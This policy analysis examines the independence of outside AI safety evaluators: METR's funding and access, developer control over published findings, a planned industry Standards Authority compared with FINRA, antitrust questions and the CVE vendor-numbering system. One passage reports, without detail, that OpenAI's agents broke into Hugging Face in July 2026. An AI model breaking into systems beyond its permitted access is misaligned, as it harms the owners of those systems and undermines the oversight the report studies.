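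His remaining objection is that AEF-1 cannot deal with a developer's power to withhold future access. This is true, but a better checklist wouldn't solve this problem either. Every evaluator that tests unreleased models has this conflict of interest, and disclosing it doesn't reduce it.

### METR's money and what it can't buy

METR has gone further than most organisations to avoid depending on developers' money. It says it accepts no payment from AI companies or their employees, apart from some free use of their products. Its money comes from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware France's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers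 are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that it had received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The two figures aren't directly comparable because commitments may cover several years, but METR clearly doesn't need developers' fees to survive.

METR still needs the developers. It disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of products give it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies". The free computing power is the smaller problem because a donor could pay for it, but only Anthropic can give METR access to an unreleased Anthropic model.

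A developer that chooses its evaluators can benefit without threatening anyone. Suppose it invites an evaluator back 95% of the time after a mild report and 70% of the time after a harsh one. After six such decisions, an evaluator that always writes mild reports has a 74% chance of still being there (0.95⁶), and one that always writes harsh reports has a 12% chance (0.7⁶). Even if every evaluator were honest, the developer would be left mostly with those who happened to think well of it. Payment from a central fund, which helped make pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest, wouldn't prevent this if the developer still chose its evaluators.

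Losing access also makes an evaluator's other work worse. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that even the best outside assessments of AI companies lack features common in established industries, such as auditors who draw extensively on non-public information. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, suggests how valuable this information can be. METR says it saw a draft of an internal review and five passages left out of the public report, and that Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. Without these, an evaluator would have had to rely on what Anthropic chose to publish.

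Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. The White House accord that AI companies signed in September calls for them to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but it is voluntary. A legal right of access would do more for independence than any further restriction on who may fund METR.

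### Who decides what evaluators publish

Developers can also control what evaluators publish about their findings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control because they were worried about trade secrets. One contract Reuters saw can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

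Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports while they established a working relationship. OpenAI said it wanted only to have confidential information removed, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

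By 15 October Anthropic had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and nearly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* described three tiers of evaluator. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and don't need approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which they may publicly challenge. METR is in the top tier, with similar publication rights and much more access, though not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

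METR's terms are good. Anthropic can't veto its findings, and the permitted redactions fall into narrow categories fixed in advance. The lowest tier, where SecureBio is now, is more worrying. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. It is sensible for Anthropic to test whether a new partner can keep secrets, but SecureBio has to write a report that needs Anthropic's approval while hoping that Anthropic will move it to a higher tier. Anthropic could remove much of this pressure by promising to move evaluators up after a fixed period unless they leaked something.

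Approval can matter even when a developer leaves the findings alone. METR employees helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, relaying Reuters, reported that OpenAI changed the final report's structure, tone and emphasis and removed non-public data, though the researchers considered the main findings unchanged. Most readers of a long report read only the beginning, so a company that decides what goes there has some influence over what the public learns.

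### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators also depend on a developer's employees to tell them where to look. In October 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to him and third parties.

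OpenAI disputed this description. It said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and that working closely with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety work.

The two accounts may contradict each other less than they seem to. If the employees sent evaluators information that OpenAI considered sensitive, they could have both broken its policy and lost their jobs over their dealings with evaluators. CNBC's report doesn't settle whose case is stronger. The employees' case would be much stronger if the evaluators needed the information and had agreed to keep it confidential, and OpenAI's would be stronger if the information had nothing to do with an evaluation.

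Even a justified dismissal could make other employees say less to evaluators if they can't tell what they're allowed to share. METR proposed on 14 October that developers allow private interviews with their staff, which would help only if the staff felt safe being frank. A developer could publish a rule that lets employees answer any question from an evaluator within the agreed scope, and AEF-1 could include a question for evaluators about whether such a rule existed. Neither would protect someone who leaked trade secrets while pretending to help an evaluation.

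### A shared network is a different problem

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), the first of Bak-Coleman's essays, focuses more on donors than on developers. It describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities help create evaluators, and staff move between all three. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into preventing AI disasters. The same people are sometimes involved in both evaluating and certifying models. Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of the certification company AIUC, sits on METR's board, used to be its chief operating officer and was a founding adviser to Transluce.

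David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has made a similar complaint, questioning METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation had ended.

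These ties could bias an evaluator in different directions. A donor who owns part of Anthropic might prefer a mild report on Anthropic and a harsh one on its competitors. A donor convinced that AI could kill everyone might prefer a harsh report on every developer. Evaluators who share that donor's outlook may, in good faith, put most of their effort into extinction risks and neglect, for example, whether a model treats job applicants fairly. These biases can leave the public with a narrow set of tests. They don't require a developer to control anything, so they count as standards capture only if the donors' stakes or the staff's old loyalties serve the companies' interests.

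Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the charities of investors in BP and Shell had created the environmental inspectors. Most people would trust such inspectors less, and METR's own policy is to consider whether a reasonable outsider would. The comparison is a little unfair to METR, though, because many people give to AI safety out of fear of the industry, and METR turns down AI companies' money. Some people who share METR's concern about extinction even think evaluators have been too helpful to the companies, as *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues.

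Money without some such tie is hard to find. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reported that AVERI, an institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies, had accepted donations from AI companies' employees. Its founder, Miles Brundage, presented these as a sign that insiders wanted more accountability. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, their industry association, would help start. This would make evaluators less reliant on a few philanthropists, but someone other than the developers would have to run the fund.

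Replacing today's evaluators with ordinary businesses wouldn't solve the problem either. A firm like Accenture has fewer ties to effective altruism, but it earns money by helping companies use the models. It would be better to have several kinds of evaluator examine the same model. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluations at Stanford, suggested to NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society groups could do some of this work. If METR, a university and a government laboratory all found the same dangerous behaviour, it would be hard to blame the result on METR's donors.

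## The Standards Authority for Frontier AI planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

An evaluator that follows AEF-1 still can't make a developer cooperate. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that could set terms for both evaluators and developers. It would write standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. It would be a self-regulatory organisation, meaning a body that an industry runs or funds and that makes rules for its members. According to press reports, no government agency would supervise it.

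### From Hassabis's essay to a working group

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposed that the United States create a standards body for the most capable AI models, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

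Industry would provide most of the funding, because testing on this scale needs scarce specialists and a lot of computing power. The body would choose the benchmarks that determine which models count as "frontier", update its tests perhaps every quarter, and eventually write its own secret tests. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models "up to 30 days before release". Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before release in the US. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes the period as at least 30 days, but in Hassabis's essay 30 days is the maximum. A developer could therefore submit a model a week before release and still comply. AEF-1's 20 business days take about four weeks, so evaluators would need nearly all of the 30 days.

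The board's make-up is also uncertain. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he wanted a majority of independent members and hoped the body would be running by the end of the year. His essay mentions only a board that "includes" independent experts. A nine-member board with two independent experts would fit that description but be three short of an independent majority.

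Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Kahn also cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that the Trump administration was considering a similar body under the SEC. Hassabis gave up running Google's AI efforts in August and is now chair of Google DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

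OpenAI gave the clearest company statement about the plan on 15 September, when it said that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's proposal (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Most of the other details come from anonymous sources. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that the three companies were already in talks before 12 September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

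Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports the authority's tentative name and planned functions but did not verify them independently. The companies reportedly wanted federal oversight at first, but a draft White House executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. This suggests that they did not set out to avoid oversight, though the account comes from the same unnamed sources.

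None of the three companies appears to have announced a launch by early December 2026, and there is no public charter or list of board members. An aggregator claimed in October that the body had formally launched, but one of the companies would need to confirm this.

### What a supervisor can do

FINRA's member firms elect some of the industry's representatives on its board, and the board itself appoints the public members, who must outnumber those from the industry. The SEC doesn't appoint the board, and its power over FINRA comes mostly from the Securities Exchange Act. Under the Act, FINRA needs the SEC's approval for most rule changes, which the SEC first publishes for comment. The SEC can also amend the rules on its own initiative. A broker that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

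| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the board? | Member firms and the board itself | Not specified | Not disclosed |
| Who approves the rules? | The board, then usually the SEC | Not specified, but with federal oversight | No government agency |
| Who can overrule it? | The SEC and the courts | Not specified, but with federal oversight | No government agency |
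| Must companies take part? | Yes, nearly all brokers that deal with the public | Not at first | Not disclosed |

Suppose the Authority's rules give auditors 30 days with a new model, and the members want to cut this to 10. If FINRA wanted to make a similar change, it would normally have to explain it publicly, outsiders could object, and the SEC could reject it. Without a supervisor, the Authority's change could take effect on the day of the vote, and the public might never learn who had asked for it. Outsiders could also only complain if the members left an outdated test in place for three years, whereas a supervisor with the SEC's powers could replace it.

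The power to certify auditors is the most worrying part of the plan. Developers already choose which evaluators to invite, and through the Authority they could also decide who qualifies to be an evaluator. An auditor that lost its certificate after a harsh report would have to use whatever appeal process the companies had created, or sue them. The antitrust cases over boilers and electrical conduit took years.

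The Authority would also be much smaller than FINRA, which has roughly 3,000 member firms and can expel one with little loss of fee income. If the three founders paid equal shares, losing one would cost the Authority a third of its income. That would make it hard for the Authority to punish any of them. A company that left could also keep releasing models, whereas a broker that FINRA expels generally has to stop dealing with the public.

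Hassabis's second stage, in which models must pass the tests, would require a law and probably a government agency to supervise the standards body. In 2022 a US appeals court struck down the law behind a private horse-racing regulator because the Federal Trade Commission had too little power over the regulator's rules. Congress amended the law within weeks to let the commission change the rules. A private AI body with binding powers and no agency supervising it could face a similar legal challenge.

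The supervisor could be an agency other than the SEC. Kahn describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations, but the Commodity Futures Trading Commission oversees one for futures trading. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves reliability standards that a private organisation writes for the electricity grid. The grid is probably a closer model for AI than stockbroking, since its standards are highly technical and one company's mistake can cut power to millions of people who aren't its customers.

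### FINRA's own record

FINRA has a supervisor, yet it has faced the same complaints that people now make about the AI plan. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of putting the brokerages that fund it ahead of small investors, and whistleblowers have said that it did little about problem brokers at major firms, as Kahn recounts. Brad Bennett, a former enforcement chief, said its fines were so low that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to follow the rules.

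A simple example illustrates Bennett's complaint. If breaking a rule saves a company $10 million a year and the regulator catches it one year in five, the fine has to exceed $50 million to make compliance cheaper. A fine of $5 million would cost the company only $1 million a year on average. AI companies with billions in revenue would need much larger penalties, and the reports about the Authority don't describe any.

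FINRA gained the power to label a risky brokerage "restricted" to warn investors, but it labeled no firms in the first year, according to SLCG Economic Consulting. SLCG identified at least 13 brokerages that it thought should have had the label, based on public records of complaints, regulatory action and links to expelled firms. SLCG advises firms that work on securities lawsuits, so it may be inclined to find fault with brokers. FINRA may also have known things about the 13 that weren't in public records, but labeling no firms in a whole year still looks lenient.

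This record doesn't show that a government agency would have regulated the same brokers better. FINRA has also expelled firms, which a regulator that existed only for show would not do. But these failures happened under SEC oversight, so FINRA's record gives little reason to expect an AI body without a supervisor to be stricter.

### The case for starting without the government

The companies know how to test frontier models, while the US government has struggled to organise itself to do so. The director of its Center for AI Standards and Innovation resigned in July after about three months. The administration had replaced its original choice because he once worked for Anthropic. If the government excludes people for having worked at a developer, it will find it hard to hire anyone who has tested these models at one.

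Improvised government action also has drawbacks. In June the administration used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted, Axios reported. With a private standard agreed in advance, developers would at least know which tests to prepare for.

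Speed is another advantage. A formal international standard takes about three years, enough time for a body that revised its tests every quarter to do so 12 times. But the Authority, like earlier industry consortia, would save part of this time by giving others less chance to object.

A private body could also apply one test in every country where its members sell their models, without waiting for a treaty. Kahn suggests that sufficiently strict standards could become the global norm, much as foreign regulators often follow the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on medicines. However, the FDA can keep a drug off the American market, which gives foreign companies a reason to satisfy it. A Chinese developer would have much less reason to submit its models to a voluntary authority. Kahn also points out that even a compulsory American test wouldn't stop a country from developing a dangerous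 model for its own military.

Government inaction is probably the best reason to start privately. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's September warnings as running into political intransigence in Washington. A flawed test that finds some dangerous behaviour is better than no test. But the Authority could make a law less likely, because companies could cite it as proof that one wasn't needed.

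Yoshua Bengio accepted that a voluntary start was pragmatic, but he wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory rules and independent audits of whether companies met them. The Authority's charter could require it to close if it has no public supervisor by a set date, perhaps two years after the launch, which would give its members a reason to lobby for a good law.

Without any new law, the companies could let universities and consumer groups choose a majority of the board, publish proposed rule changes for comment, and record who asked for them. Government inaction therefore doesn't justify their keeping all the other powers for themselves.

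### The cost of a test for large and small firms

Much of the work of complying with the Authority's standards would cost a small developer about as much as a large one. The Authority hasn't published prices, but if compliance cost $20 million a year, including staff, security and computing power, that would be 0.03% of revenue for a company that takes in $65 billion a year and 40% for one that takes in $50 million. Established firms may therefore welcome such rules, as Stigler's theory of capture predicts.

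On 13 September Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to "who writes them, who gets to participate", according to The Straits Times. Gomez has an interest in the dispute because Cohere competes with these laboratories, but he is right that the founders of a standards body can write rules that suit their own way of working.

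The calculation above overstates the problem for most start-ups, since few companies with $50 million in revenue train frontier models. If a model costs $1 billion to train, $20 million of testing adds only 2% to that cost. The fixed cost matters more to laboratories that train good models cheaply or give them away, because they may have little revenue to pay for the tests.

Duties that increase with a model's capability would help most small firms. Hassabis would exempt any model below the frontier, including those of start-ups and universities. Amodei would regulate only developers at or near the frontier, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Neither plan would burden a small company that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model. But a challenger would face the full cost of compliance just as it caught up with the leaders, when they have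 the most reason to want it slowed down.

Whoever sets the threshold therefore has a lot of power. Suppose a model counts as frontier if it scores 80 on the Authority's benchmarks, and a start-up is about to release one that should score 78. If the members lower the threshold to 75, the start-up owes $20 million. They may well be right to lower it, because a model that scores 78 could be nearly as dangerous as one that scores 80. But outsiders couldn't tell whether safety or competition had motivated the change, so the founders shouldn't set the threshold.

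California's SB 53, a transparency law from 2025, instead imposes some duties on developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power, and extra duties on those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. This spares small companies some of the cost, but it also exempts them from the extra duties even if their models are dangerous.

It would be better to give equally capable models the same tests and split the cost in proportion to revenue. A levy of 0.2% would cost the company with $65 billion in revenue $130 million and the one with $50 million only $100,000. This would answer much of the objection, though it wouldn't cover a developer's internal costs, such as better security. The largest companies would also fund most of the Authority's work, so the levy should be compulsory and should not give them votes on the board.

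### Sacks, Amodei and the charge of capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was to blame for a rush of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, was designed to spare smaller companies.

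Sacks was much friendlier to Hassabis's idea, which he thought had merit and preferred over direct government regulation of frontier AI. This preference makes more sense if he mainly objects to government power than if he mainly worries about capture, because large companies should find it easier to control a body they fund than a public agency.

Amodei has moved in the other direction, calling in June 2026 for binding regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he acknowledged that critics accused Anthropic of regulatory capture when it advocated regulation. In November, he set out five principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* and Mynavi News describe these principles.

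- Developers would assess a model's risks before training it and before using it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Each company would have to host embedded evaluators.
- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and a regulator could extend this period.
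- Models above certain levels of capability would have to meet matching safety and security standards, or the government could stop their training or use.

Several details make this an unlikely way for Anthropic to protect itself. Companies that followed the rules would still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness. States could pass stricter laws in many areas, although large companies usually prefer a single national rule. The waiting period would tend to hurt whichever company was ahead, because competitors could catch up while it waited.

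Other parts could still benefit a leading developer. New entrants would find the audits and security requirements expensive, and licensed testers might depend on the companies as evaluators do now. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow down. A slowdown that held every company to the same pace would preserve that lead.

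Anthropic has postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, though no law yet requires either. However, it plans to test a waiting period of only 14 days, about a fifth of the average period Amodei proposes for the law. A short wait may be sensible for a first trial, but it also suggests that the company is reluctant to wait much longer than its competitors.

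Sacks's charge is hard to support, although Anthropic's motives remain uncertain. Capture requires a rule that hurts the public, and most of these proposals would make Anthropic easier to inspect, stop or sue. The details of a future bill, especially who licenses the testers and who sets the thresholds, would be better evidence than the essay.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have had "a chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Some critics think they are too weak. Representative Greg Casar, for example, has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. People who want such a ban will see little value in a standard for testing these systems, whoever writes it.

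### The White House accord and the new Congress

The other voluntary arrangement is the accord that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed with President Trump in September. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) explains that it focuses on measures such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors. The accord left room for later regulation, but Trump has encouraged the industry to practise "self-policing".

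The accord and the planned Authority could easily fit together, because the accord calls for outside auditors and the Authority would certify them. A company could satisfy both by hiring an auditor approved by a body it had helped create. This might work well if that body had strict standards. But the president's involvement wouldn't make the accord equivalent to SEC supervision, because no agency would have to approve the Authority's rules or hear complaints about them.

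InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reported that Amodei welcomed the accord in November but warned that even one company going back on its voluntary commitments could endanger the public. Competition makes going back on commitments more likely. If six companies each have a 90% chance of keeping a promise for a year, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all six keep it is only 53% (0.9⁶). Once one company breaks the promise, the others have less reason to keep it.

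A law may have become more likely since the accord. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November's elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto a law he thought would slow the industry. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. Companies that say they want binding rules could help by lobbying Republicans for a particular bill, which would be better evidence of their sincerity than signing another voluntary promise.

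### Antitrust exemptions for safety cooperation

Three leading competitors that agree on common rules must also consider antitrust law. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) traces a new phase of the debate to Amodei's September essay, which called on the industry to slow down deliberately. The antitrust risk depends heavily on what the companies agree to do.

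Sharing a method for detecting dangerous behaviour carries fairly low antitrust risk, because it helps everyone test better and leaves each company free to compete. An agreement to stop using an auditor is riskier, since it could look like a boycott. An agreement to delay new models is riskier still, because customers would have to wait for better products. Competitors who agree to restrict what they sell generally fare badly under antitrust law, even if they have a good reason.

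FINRA has more protection from antitrust claims because the SEC supervises it. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court allowed an antitrust claim after the exchange made its members cut off two outside brokers' telephone connections without giving the brokers an explanation or a hearing. The SEC had no power to review that decision. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the court held that the exchange's fixed commissions were immune, largely because the SEC had the power to review them and was using it. An AI body without a supervisor would be more like the exchange in *Silver*, so the companies may have lost some legal protection when they gave up on federal oversight.

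Congress could remove much of the uncertainty by exempting safety cooperation from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act is a partial model. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they cooperate under a government-sponsored voluntary agreement. The federal government used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Companies must stay within the agreement, and the antitrust authorities help to monitor it.

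An exemption for AI could similarly cover shared tests, warnings about dangerous behaviour and temporary delays that a public agency had approved. It shouldn't cover prices, wages or decisions about which competitors may enter the market. Companies would notify the government of their meetings and keep minutes, and the exemption would expire after a few years unless Congress renewed it.

A broader exemption would be dangerous because it would also protect the Authority's worst decisions. If the founders used their certification rules to exclude a critical auditor, or moved the frontier threshold to hurt a competitor, an antitrust claim might be the victim's only remedy. Carlon won its case against the steel companies because the law gave them no immunity for packing a private association's vote. Congress should therefore not exempt the Authority's decisions from antitrust claims unless a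 public agency can review them.

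## CVE: a shared vulnerability format in which vendors number their own flaws

The planned Authority would write rules for reporting safety incidents as well as for testing. Cybersecurity has had a common format for a similar purpose since 1999. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures program (CVE) gives each publicly known software flaw one identifier, so that a bank, its software supplier and a security company know they mean the same flaw. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) pays for the program, and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, runs it. More than 500 organisations can assign the identifiers, according to *Smart Contracts Claimed Vulnerable by the CVE Database* (2026), and many of them make the products that contain the flaws.

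### From a bug to a numbered record

Suppose a researcher finds that FileBox 5.2, an invented file-sharing program, lets any visitor download other people's files. To get an identifier for the flaw, she needs a numbering body, an organisation that the CVE Program has authorised to assign identifiers. Under the program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, each numbering body has a defined scope, and the one with the most appropriate scope gets the first chance to assign. If FileBox's maker is a numbering body, it will usually get that first chance.

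The maker decides whether the report describes a real vulnerability. If it agrees, it can reserve a number, which it must give to the researcher, and publish the details once it has a fix. After making the number public, it has 72 hours to publish the record, which might look like this.

| Field | Required? | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Yes | CVE-1900-0001 (a prefix for examples) |
| Affected product | Yes, at least one | FileBox 5.2 |
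| Type or cause | Yes, once known | Missing permission check |
| Description | Yes | A visitor can download other users' files |
| Public reference | Yes | The maker's security notice |
| Fixed version | Recommended | FileBox 5.3 |
| Severity score | No | Blank |
| Who found it | No | Blank |

Many customers use a vulnerability's severity score to decide what to fix first, but the vendor can leave it out. *Half-Day Vulnerabilities* (2023) found that, on average across vendors, 35% of vulnerabilities initially had no score on the usual 0-to-10 scale.

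The maker also controls corrections. It should fix important errors, and it can reject its own published record if it decides there was no vulnerability, but it must explain why. Anyone may dispute a record, but other organisations can change one only in limited circumstances, such as an emergency in which the maker has failed to make a critical correction.

### When the vendor refuses

A vendor has an incentive not to number its own flaws, because a published flaw can reduce its sales. Customers who compare companies by counting their CVE records may also mistake an honest vendor for a careless one. The CVE Program's *CNA Rules v2.0*, which took effect in 2018, listed "the ability to control the disclosure of vulnerability information" among the benefits of joining.

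The researcher's options after a refusal depend on whether the flaw is already public. If it is, and the maker declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root must decide whether the vulnerability exists. If the Root decides it does, it has up to 72 hours from learning of the refusal to get another numbering body to assign the number. The maker can therefore delay the number by about six days if everyone meets the deadlines.

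If the flaw has not been made public and the vendor denies that it is a vulnerability, the researcher has to start a dispute. The 2022 version of the CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy* sent disputes first to the numbering body that had made the decision, and gave it three business days to acknowledge the complaint and five to rule on it. This resembles the procedure at ASME, where T. R. Hardin answered a letter he had helped to write. VulDB's *CNA Rules* lists a newer dispute policy from July 2025.

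Under these rules, the researcher can get an independent decision sooner by publishing the flaw, but attackers may then learn about it before customers have a fix.

Reporters can't avoid the vendor by going to a different numbering body either. VulDB, a vulnerability database that assigns numbers itself, first asks the responsible body to accept, reject or dispute a report, according to VulDB's *CVE Numbering Authority*. If the vendor accepts, VulDB hands the whole process over to it.

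The August 2026 rules closed one loophole by requiring numbering bodies to offer a way to request a number without terms that would prevent assignment or publication. A body that doesn't do so loses its right of first refusal. This matters because some companies pay for bug reports on condition that the finder keeps quiet.

### How often do vendors hold back?

No study appears to have measured how often vendors wrongly refuse to number their own flaws. This would be hard to measure from the database, because a refused report usually leaves no record there. However, there are documented cases of late or overly narrow records.

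Fortinet, which makes security equipment and numbers its own flaws, fixed a serious one in its FortiWeb product in late October 2025 without mentioning it in the release notes. It published the CVE record on 14 November, after outside researchers had reported that attackers were using the flaw. The 72-hour limit didn't prevent this delay, because it starts only when someone makes the CVE number public. Keeping quiet about a fix can protect customers who haven't installed it yet, but that is a weak reason for silence when attackers already know about the flaw.

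A vendor can also describe a flaw too narrowly. In September 2023 Google published a record for a flaw in how Chrome handled WebP images. The faulty code was in libwebp, a library that many other programs used, but a reader of the record could easily have thought that only Chrome needed an update. About two weeks later Google published a broader record, then withdrew it as a duplicate and widened the original. Google probably made this mistake in a hurry and had little to gain from it, but a company that thinks mainly about its own products can easily make the same one.

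There is evidence that many makers of AI products don't respond to vulnerability reports at all. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) describes reporting flaws in AI agents that handle email to 67 vendors. All four makers of the underlying frameworks acknowledged the problem, but only 18 of the 63 application makers (29%) did. The reports led to 16 CVE numbers, which the paper withholds because the vendors hadn't yet fixed the flaws. Many of the application makers probably aren't numbering bodies, so the low response rate is better evidence of neglect than of abuse of the right of first refusal.

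CVE records make it hard to compare how vendors treat outsiders' reports with how they treat their own discoveries. *Never Emitted* (2026) examined 303 records tied to security notices on GitHub. In 249 of them (82%), the field for how the flaw was discovered was set to "unknown", often even though the record linked to a notice that named the reporter. Another six CVE numbers, 1.9% of the pool, appeared in published notices but had no record in the official service. These could easily be clerical errors.

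Vendors could also minimise their flaws through severity ratings. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) compares ratings for companies including Microsoft, Cisco and Oracle, and finds that they diverge. Divergence alone doesn't show that a vendor is hiding danger, since the vendor may know that attackers can't easily reach the faulty code in its product.

The program could get much better evidence by requiring each numbering body to report how many requests it refused and having a Root re-examine a random sample of those refusals. If about 10% of refusals were wrong, checking 200 would usually give an estimate within four percentage points of the true rate. The repeat measurements of pollution in Gujarat worked on the same principle.

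### Why vendors do the numbering

Vendors usually know their products best, and outsiders make mistakes too. In 2023 an old, minor bug in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received a CVE number that curl's developers hadn't asked for. The US government's National Vulnerability Database first rated the bug 9.8 out of 10, then lowered the score to 3.3. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, asked MITRE to withdraw the record, but MITRE only marked it as disputed.

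Curl has since become a numbering body, and Feedbagel's *Inside a CVE dispute* quotes its developers' assessment of the change, which includes "No more bogus CVEs". They also get numbers for real flaws more quickly. A less honest project could use the same power to block valid records. But vendor control can also produce more records than users want. Linux kernel developers, who began numbering their own flaws in 2024, assign numbers so readily that many users complain about the volume.

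The number of flaws is the other reason to rely on vendors. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Rules* explained that the program's board spread the work among many organisations because a central operation couldn't keep up. AI has since made keeping up much harder. Partners in an Anthropic security project found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. If a central body spent two hours on each, it would need about 370 full-time staff for those four months. Some of these flaws won't need a number because they are duplicates or affect unreleased software, but someone still has to identify those.

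Central staff would also need help from the vendors. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, CISA's Daniel Larson said that numbering bodies of last resort depend on suppliers' knowledge of their products, and that overloaded suppliers can become a bottleneck. O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, reported in November that getting a number can already take from almost no time to months, depending on who assigns it.

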